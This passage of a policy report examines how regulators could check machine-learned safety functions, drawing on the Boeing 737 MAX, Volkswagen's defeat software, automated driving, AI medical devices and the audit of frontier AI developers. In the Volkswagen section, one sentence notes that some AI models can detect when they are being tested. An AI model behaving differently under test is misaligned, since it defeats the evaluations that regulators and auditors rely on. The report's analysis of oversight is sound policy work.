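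The backlog of biocide applications also suggests that legal power alone doesn't ensure timely approvals, because HSE had full power to approve or refuse them. If Parliament required HSE to approve every learned safety function before sale, a backlog of robots awaiting approval would probably build up in the first few years.

Even with more staff, HSE would have no list of machines with learned safety functions, and its inspectors could not examine training images that a supplier had deleted. New legal duties to register such machines and keep training data would address both problems.

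The two diagnoses also overlap, because some powers save money. The ICO's new power to make a company pay for a technical report lets the regulator get an expert examination without hiring the expert. A similar power would let HSE order an audit of a robot's camera and make the manufacturer pay, even if the audit found no breach. HSE would still need someone who could tell the auditor what to look for and notice if the report missed it.

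## What happened when other regulators relied on makers' own tests?

HSE has apparently published no check of a learned safety function, so the evidence about trusting makers' tests has to come from other regulators. They have relied on makers' tests of an airliner, diesel cars, driving software and medical devices that use machine learning. Boeing's and Volkswagen's software followed written rules, so it was easier to check than the warehouse robot's camera.

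### Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress has long encouraged the agency to delegate parts of that work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing has a large unit of these employees, who are paid by the company but act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the agency's rules. This differs from self-certification because the FAA can keep any decision for itself.

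The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

In 2012, Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that any of the four FAA-authorised Boeing employees who knew of this result told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose it.

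The FAA could have seen more of the safety work on MCAS than it did. It initially kept the safety documents for its own review, then passed them to Boeing's unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, without the assumptions behind it. Boeing scattered its description of MCAS among several documents, and did not update some of them after it extended the software to low-speed flight. In 2013 an authorised employee had agreed that Boeing should not emphasise MCAS as a new function, because emphasising it might raise costs and lead to closer scrutiny.

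The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and it had to audit the unit as well as approve the documents the FAA had not delegated to it.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. After that crash, the FAA told pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, and in December 2018 it estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them three days after the second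 crash.

In 2016, an authorised Boeing employee raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, but did not pass them to the FAA. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it put the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands first on its list of safety issues. So Boeing staff had recognised both problems before the aircraft entered service.

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's closeness to the company. The international team said that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible given what the FAA hadn't seen. The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that better compliance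 with it wouldn't have been enough.

For the redesign, the FAA made the compliance decisions itself, according to HSToday. In December 2020, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which tightened the FAA's control over Boeing's authorised staff and made it illegal to interfere with their work. The Act has sections on disclosing safety-critical information and limiting delegation. It also removed an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" the functions that a company's unit was authorised to perform, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The watchdog made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open.

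A regulator gains little from repeating a test if the maker can coach the people taking part. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA ran while recertifying the aircraft, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA had also delegated to Boeing the job of checking that each finished aircraft matched the approved design. It took this job back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks to issue each aircraft's certificate. The FAA (2026) reported that the two had comparable production quality findings over eight months, and it returned the job to Boeing from 20 July 2026. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), the watchdog had criticised an earlier attempt to return it in 2023, partly because the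 FAA had no objective criteria for doing so.

The alternating weeks are one of the few direct comparisons between a maker's checks and a regulator's. Boeing knew about the comparison, so its inspectors may have been more careful than usual. Such a comparison also couldn't have caught the flaw in MCAS, because the flaw was in the approved design. HSE could use the method to find out whether a factory builds its robots consistently, but not whether the camera's software can recognise someone kneeling.

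### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen designed its cars to pass the official test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures exhaust pollution in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Makers run the test and send in the results, and the EPA repeats about 15–20% of the tests. The EPA was therefore checking at the greatest of the three depths, at least for that sample.

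Repeating the test didn't help, because the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected it. The software used signs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It turned the pollution controls up fully during a test and down on the road. Rerunning the robot maker's 10,000 images could mislead an inspector in the same way if the maker had tuned the camera to them, even with no intent to deceive. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, which makes published tests even less reliable.

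Outside approval didn't catch the software in Europe either. A national authority had to approve each type of car, usually after a private testing company had run or witnessed the laboratory test. Volkswagen still sold about 8.5 million of the affected cars in the EU, out of about 11 million worldwide. The European Commission's scientists had put measuring equipment in cars and reported in 2011 that diesels emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. They had no evidence of cheating, but their findings gave regulators good reason to doubt the laboratory test four years before the scandal.

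The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that advises regulators, wanted to show Europeans that diesels could run cleanly under stricter American rules. It paid a team at West Virginia University, reportedly less than $100,000, to measure three diesel cars in 2013 with portable instruments in the boot, on routes around Californian cities. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed in California's laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

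The team did not know why the results differed, and it took regulators over a year to find out. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the tests, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. That threat seems to have mattered at least as much as the measurements. HSE does not approve self-certified robots, so it could only threaten to prohibit their use.

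The EPA then told manufacturers that it would also test cars under unannounced conditions. The EU added a road test for new types of car from September 2017, initially allowing them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine their makers. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

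Nobody could have found this problem by waiting for accidents. Researchers estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars would cause about 59 early deaths, but no doctor could have traced any of them to a Volkswagen. The same could happen with a safety system whose failures leave no obvious sign, such as a gas detector that slightly underestimates how much gas workers breathe in over several years.

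### Driver assistance and automated driving in the United States

US car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before sale. NHTSA buys some cars to check them against the standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. None of the standards sets a minimum performance for software that drives, so a maker can sell such software after whatever tests it thinks sufficient. NHTSA usually becomes involved when it suspects a defect.

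NHTSA's main source of information is a 2021 order that requires makers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, so makers no longer have to report some of the less serious driver-assistance crashes. The reports show what went wrong on the road, but not what the maker tested before selling the car.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 in which someone died and foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to have played a part. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than two years after the investigation began,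 and sent them a software update meant to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update had worked, citing 20 crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. The first investigation had taken 32 months, and Tesla had been selling the system since 2015. In October 2024, NHTSA also began investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the software had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes.

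Tesla did not have a complete record of its own crashes. Its cars mostly reported a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device fired, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla could therefore know its software thoroughly and still be wrong about how often it failed. An investigator of the warehouse robot would have a similar problem if the robot recorded collisions but not the times a worker jumped clear.

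A maker may also give regulators an incomplete account of what it knows. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit later that month, and the company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000.

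In Austin, Texas, the school district found a problem with the robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. By late 2025, the district had used cameras on its buses to count about 20 occasions when a robotaxi illegally passed a stopped school bus, including some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The district wasn't trying to test driving software, but its cameras gave it an independent record of one dangerous situation.

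NHTSA has had fewer people for this work. It had about 770 staff at the start of 2025, and Reuters reported that year that the agency expected to lose more than a quarter of them, mostly through voluntary departures. Dismissals that February also affected the small office NHTSA had set up in 2023 to deal with automated vehicles. In 2023, when NHTSA had more staff, the department's watchdog criticised it for missing its own investigation deadlines.

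In 2026 the US government chose to write rules for the finished product instead of examining each maker's tests. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that NHTSA withdrew a proposed programme for automated vehicles in June. Companies that joined would have given NHTSA independent assessments of their safety cases. The programme was voluntary, so the makers with the weakest evidence could have stayed out, but it would have given NHTSA's staff practice in reading makers' evidence. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

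NHTSA has put $5 million over three years into a consortium that will gather data for the first performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the consortium and a new kind of permission for Zoox. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheels or pedals, so the company needed an exemption from parts of eight existing standards. NHTSA attached a condition to the exemption that lets it issue operating authorisations and update them as the software changes. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has more control over Zoox than over Tesla, because Tesla's cars have ordinary controls and need no exemption.

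Until performance standards exist, NHTSA has to rely on enforcement. In July 2026 the Transportation Department told developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes rules that NHTSA proposed in October for optional cyan lamps that would identify automated vehicles. Lamps are much easier to standardise than a vehicle's ability to notice a stopped school bus.

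### Medical devices that use machine learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads makers' test results for medical devices that use AI before the devices go on sale, and can ask for more. Makers usually test the software on stored patient records. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 of these devices, most of them for reading scans. Most went through a route in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA publishes a summary of each successful application, and researchers have used these summaries to see what the makers tested.

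In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined 130 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. Makers had tested 126 of them only on retrospective data, meaning cases already collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which tests the software on new patients as they arrive. The FDA's public summaries gave no sample size for 59 devices, and the median for the other 71 was 300 patients.

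Three hundred patients is a small number for a test meant to cover many hospitals. Suppose 150 of them have the disease and the software finds 135, or 90%. The true rate is then probably between 84% and 94%. If 15 of the 150 belong to a particular ethnic group and the software finds 14 of them, its true rate for that group could be from about 70% to 99%. The FDA would need a much larger sample to tell whether the software worked as well for that group as for other patients.

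The public often can't tell who the patients were. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in 2024 and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity and more than 80% omitted the patients' ages. Windecker and colleagues looked at 903 devices in 2025 and found a clinical performance study for about 56%. Of those studies, 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised trials.

These studies probably understate what the FDA knows, because they draw on short public summaries and reviewers see the full application. The application may include patients' ages and sample sizes that the summary leaves out. The studies are therefore better evidence that doctors and hospitals can't check the tests than that the FDA didn't. But if a summary mentions no prospective trial, the maker probably didn't run one, since it would have every reason to mention such a costly trial.

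Software can perform much worse in a new hospital. Wu's group trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, and the models did less well on X-rays from others. A more serious example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, sold it to hospitals, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed how they had set up the test, but the researchers had the hospital's own records. Hundreds of other hospitals had adopted the model without publishing a comparable check.

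Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that clinical testing before sale is worthwhile, though companies that pay for it may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Most of the devices had no known problem, but some faults will have gone unnoticed.

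The FDA has changed how it handles updates, in a way that would be useful for the robot's retrained camera. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can update the software within those limits without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asked makers to describe their test data, report performance for different groups of patients and explain how they will watch for drift.

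The FDA's capacity is less certain than its methods. In February 2025 the government dismissed staff in the FDA's medical device centre, including AI specialists, then asked some of them to return within days. In March the health department announced 3,500 job cuts across the FDA, but said these would not affect device reviewers. Makers' fees, over $24,000 for a standard application in 2025, cover part of the cost of reviews, so the FDA has steadier funding for this work than HSE has for machinery. But reviewers need support from statisticians and software experts, and an exemption for people with the title of reviewer might not protect those supporting jobs.

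### Do these failures show that makers shouldn't test their own products?

Investigators and journalists write about products that fail, so well-known cases will make companies' own tests look worse than they are. Most of the products that Boeing, car makers and medical device companies have tested themselves have caused no scandal. Accident rates help to correct for this bias, and in aviation they are quite favourable to makers. The international team that criticised the certification of MCAS also reported that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout that time. Crew training, backup systems and the reporting of near misses also keep passengers safe, so delegation can't explain all of this very good record, but it was evidently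 compatible with it.

Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The margin of error was wide, from 39% to 99%. Although the researchers work for the company, outsiders can check the crashes against the reports that NHTSA makes public, so the result is more credible than most makers' claims. Tesla also publishes crash rates for Autopilot, but these compare driving that is mostly on motorways with driving on all roads, which makes the software look safer than it is.

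Comparisons between whole countries are weaker evidence. In 2023 about 1.26 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, and about 0.49 in Great Britain, where an authority approves each type of car before sale. Americans drive larger vehicles, wear seat belts less often and have different roads, so the rules for approving cars may explain little of the gap.

The best argument for makers' tests is that makers know their products best. In a blog post on the FAA's decision, View from the Wing argues that the agency could never reproduce Boeing's technical organisation, and the international team agreed that delegation gives regulators a pool of expertise. But although Boeing had the simulator result and Volkswagen had written the software, neither company told its regulator what it knew. Requiring makers to hand over unfavourable results is therefore probably more useful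 than trying to repeat all their work. HSE could ask the robot's maker for every test it ran, including those it abandoned, much as the 2020 Act requires aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information.

Makers know less about how their products behave in use. Tesla missed crashes, Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after a software update, and Epic's model did worse at Michigan than the company had reported. For learned systems, the people who run the site where the product is used may have the most useful evidence, and they can sometimes collect it cheaply. A warehouse's cameras, for example, might show how often workers step out of a robot's way, which a factory test would not reveal.

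Regulators will seldom be able to tell from accident rates whether a single type of workplace robot is safe. A fleet of 100 robots moving day and night at 1.5 metres a second would take about 19 years to cover the 56.7 million miles behind Waymo's figure. Robots in busy aisles meet more people per mile than cars do, so injuries could show up sooner, but the maker would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

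## Can outside certifiers and auditors do the checking?

HSE is unlikely to learn from accident rates whether a warehouse robot is safe, and it hasn't said how many of its staff could audit the maker's test. A private firm could do the audit instead, at the maker's expense. European governments have relied on such firms for decades to check lifts, medical implants and some machinery, and California is starting to do something similar for the developers of frontier models. In both cases the checkers depend on the companies they check for fees or access, so it matters a lot who supervises them.

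### How a firm becomes an approved or notified body

A firm that wants to certify machinery for the British market applies to the government to become an approved body. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company that the government recognises as the national accreditation body, examines the firm's staff, procedures and independence, usually against an international standard for organisations that certify products. If UKAS is satisfied, a minister can designate the firm for particular types of product. UKAS reassesses the firm regularly, and the minister can suspend or withdraw the designation. In the EU, each national government designates its own bodies, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object.

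The maker chooses the approved body and pays its fees, and the approved body pays UKAS. This costs taxpayers very little, but it makes each organisation a customer of the one that checks it. The machinery rules limit shopping around by requiring a maker to declare that it hasn't applied to another body for the same product, and a body that refuses a certificate to tell the others. But a maker can still ask around beforehand and pick the body with a reputation for being quick.

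The Commission's public database lists more than 100 notified bodies for machinery under the 2006 directive, and the British list is much shorter. Not all of these firms could examine the robot's camera, because each is designated only for particular products, and a firm that has tested presses for 30 years may never have employed anyone who has trained a vision model.

Great Britain has no approved bodies specifically for AI, because it has no AI law to approve them under. Some certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A robot maker could hold that certificate without having tested whether its camera detects people who are kneeling.

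### The EU AI Act's two routes

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, control the quality of their training and test data, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, among other things. The Act has two procedures for showing compliance.

Under internal control, the maker checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. Under the other procedure, a notified body does both checks. It is entitled to see the training and test data, can ask for more tests, and can run its own if it isn't satisfied with the maker's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. An assessor with these powers could compare the robot maker's two sets of images and find the near-identical frames, if someone had kept the images.

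Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk need only internal control, including AI for recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity also need only internal control, although they are probably the listed use closest to HSE's work.

The exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their makers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

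AI inside a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, generally follows that law's procedure. For the robot's camera, that law is the Machinery Regulation, which requires a notified body to assess safety functions that use machine learning.

The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the lack of harmonised standards, which it had originally requested by April 2025, and the late designation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The two problems made each other worse, because a biometrics company without a standard to follow has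 to find a notified body, and many countries hadn't yet named the authority that would designate one.

Something similar had happened with medical devices after a 2017 EU law made notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. Fewer of them did so than the Commission had hoped. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new law and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines the following year, partly to avoid shortages of devices in hospitals. Britain would risk the same delay if it made outside assessment of learned safety functions compulsory before finding out how many firms could do it.

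### What TÜV Rheinland missed

The stricter rules for medical devices followed a scandal over breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as its notified body. PIP then filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and French officials found the industrial silicone when they inspected the factory in March 2010. Around 300,000 or more women received PIP implants, about 47,000 of them in Britain.

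TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, with notice each time. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court a few months later. French courts disagreed for years, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it, and a French court had convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

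As the European court interpreted the law, a certifier could meet its legal duties and still approve a dangerous product for a decade. The EU has since changed the law, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be an unannounced visit to a customer's site to compare the robot's camera software with the approved version. Without such a check, the maker could retrain the model the week after certification and nobody outside the company would know.

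Fraud on PIP's scale is rare, and a competent assessor would probably be more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a developer splitting video frames at random between training and test data. But an assessor who works only from documents may miss both kinds of problem.

### Auditors of AI developers

Auditors of frontier AI companies work with much less structure than notified bodies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they said there were no standards for how they deal with the companies or what their reports must include. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has lobbied for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

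In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (the text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations, covering their technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and decide when to suspend them. Companies don't have to hire one, and an organisation can charge the company it assesses the market rate as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

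One earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Another would have given certified developers a defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the law as signed, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. Dropping the defence was probably an improvement, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been most useful to the companies with the most to hide, and they would have looked for the most lenient auditor. The loss of the state standards matters more, because the agency will now judge auditors partly on methods the auditors propose themselves.

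BSA, the software industry's trade body, objects that a state scheme could depart from international standards, though it acknowledges that the agency must align with existing standards where practicable. Companies that sell robots in several countries would make the same argument to HSE. The argument has some merit, because OECD countries accept one another's chemical studies, and this has saved a lot of duplicated testing.

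Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system complies with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it.

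A registry doesn't establish that the people on it are competent, and even a simple one costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the scheme, reports the agency's estimate that running it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. By comparison, the British government's 2024 fund for improving AI skills at all its regulators was £10 million in total.

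Newsom then asked four experts how to strengthen these laws, and they reported on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News reported that they recommended the state require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. According to CalMatters, they also recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider choosing each company's auditor. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the experts want audits to assess risk accurately and not become "regulatory theater". The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature acts on them, and they cover only catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't apply to a warehouse robot.

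Illinois's SB 315 addresses frontier AI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, say that California's 2025 transparency law inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York. They describe an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. This approach resembles British goal-setting law and has the same weakness if the public body can't understand the evidence.

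At the US federal level, companies have only promised to use outside auditors. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can presumably find another auditor. NPR reported at the time that no law required outside evaluation of frontier models.

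### Soft pressure

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators have told her they worry about whether companies will let them back in. She asked what they avoid saying as a result.

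METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products still give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with them. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but an outsider can't tell how much these ties have affected its findings.

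Companies can also weaken an audit by leaving too little time for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio cut back its assessment. An approved body with only four days to examine the robot's camera would also have to leave something out, probably the physical trials.

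Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares these arrangements with the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that governments and companies pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A common fund would deal with the problem of fees, but METR's experience suggests that access would still be a problem. Having the state assign auditors would deal with both, since an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last client.

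There is good evidence for this from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own private auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

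Under the old system, auditors had reported many factories as just inside the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from assignment or from the repeat measurements. Auditing smoke is also simpler than auditing a learned system, where an honest auditor could still miss a leak between training and test images.

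### What the regulator would still need to know

If Britain made outside assessment compulsory, HSE would need fewer people than if it did the assessments itself, but it would still need experts. Five specialists could repeat roughly 60 audits a year, or 12 per body if there were five approved bodies. Finding no errors in 12 of a body's audits would rule out only an error rate above about 22%, so HSE might not notice that one of the five was much worse than the others.

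A cheaper way to compare the bodies would be to send them all the same test files, some with deliberate flaws. Laboratories already do something similar, called proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends each of them identical samples and compares the answers. A body that usually misses half of such flaws would have a 3% chance of finding all five in a set. Because every body would get the same files, HSE's specialists could spend their time making them convincing. The files would work best if the bodies didn't know they were a test.

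In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies by submitting documents for an imaginary hip implant, based on a design with known problems, and found one that was prepared to approve it. They could do this because they had medical advisers who knew what was wrong with the design. HSE would likewise need someone able to find a leak in a robot maker's image data before it could plant one as a test.

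HSE doesn't accredit approved bodies, so it would also have to pass what it learned to UKAS and the minister. UKAS uses outside technical experts on its assessment visits, and HSE's specialists could join them. HSE would need to share accident reports too, because an assessor can't correct its methods if it never learns that a certified robot hit someone.

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies they assess. Two people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined AI companies, a contributor going to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. HSE would recruit from the same small pool, at public-sector salaries.

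### Would competing auditors learn faster?

Gillian Hadfield, one of Newsom's four experts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that an agency can never keep up and that the government should stop expecting it to. They propose that the government set the safety result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods.

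Private auditors have some advantages. They can pay more than a government department and start using a new test without a public consultation. An auditor that examined cameras for 20 robot makers would also see mistakes that no single maker would recognise as common. Countries have spent about seven years agreeing how to run trials of drone spraying, which suggests that official methods can be very slow to develop. Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on testing AI models. It said the bill would create a market for verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

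If makers choose their own auditors, they will tend to prefer ones who are fast, cheap and unlikely to find anything, and auditors will learn to compete on those qualities. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Auditors may also keep their best tests secret from rivals, which would leave each to learn the same lessons separately. Siegel-Singh wants auditors to publish their results so that other evaluators can judge the work.

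Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would have to oversee the private regulators and take away the licences of those that fail. If HSE assigned the work, repeated some of it and published how many planted flaws each body had caught, auditors would have a reason to compete on accuracy, and their speed would then be an advantage. HSE could begin with one kind of product, such as cameras that detect people around mobile robots, for which it might find enough assessors to compare. Until HSE can tell a careful audit from a careless one, the quality of the audit will depend on which auditor the maker chooses.

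## Can a specialist state body test AI systems on regulators' behalf?

A public laboratory that takes no fees from the companies it tests would avoid one of the conflicts of interest that private auditors face. Britain already has one for AI, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs more than 100 technical staff and has tested most of the leading models. But it has no legal powers, and the systems it knows best have little in common with the camera on a warehouse robot.

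### What AISI is and what it costs

The government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million. That November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to dangers such as cyber attacks and AI helping people make weapons.

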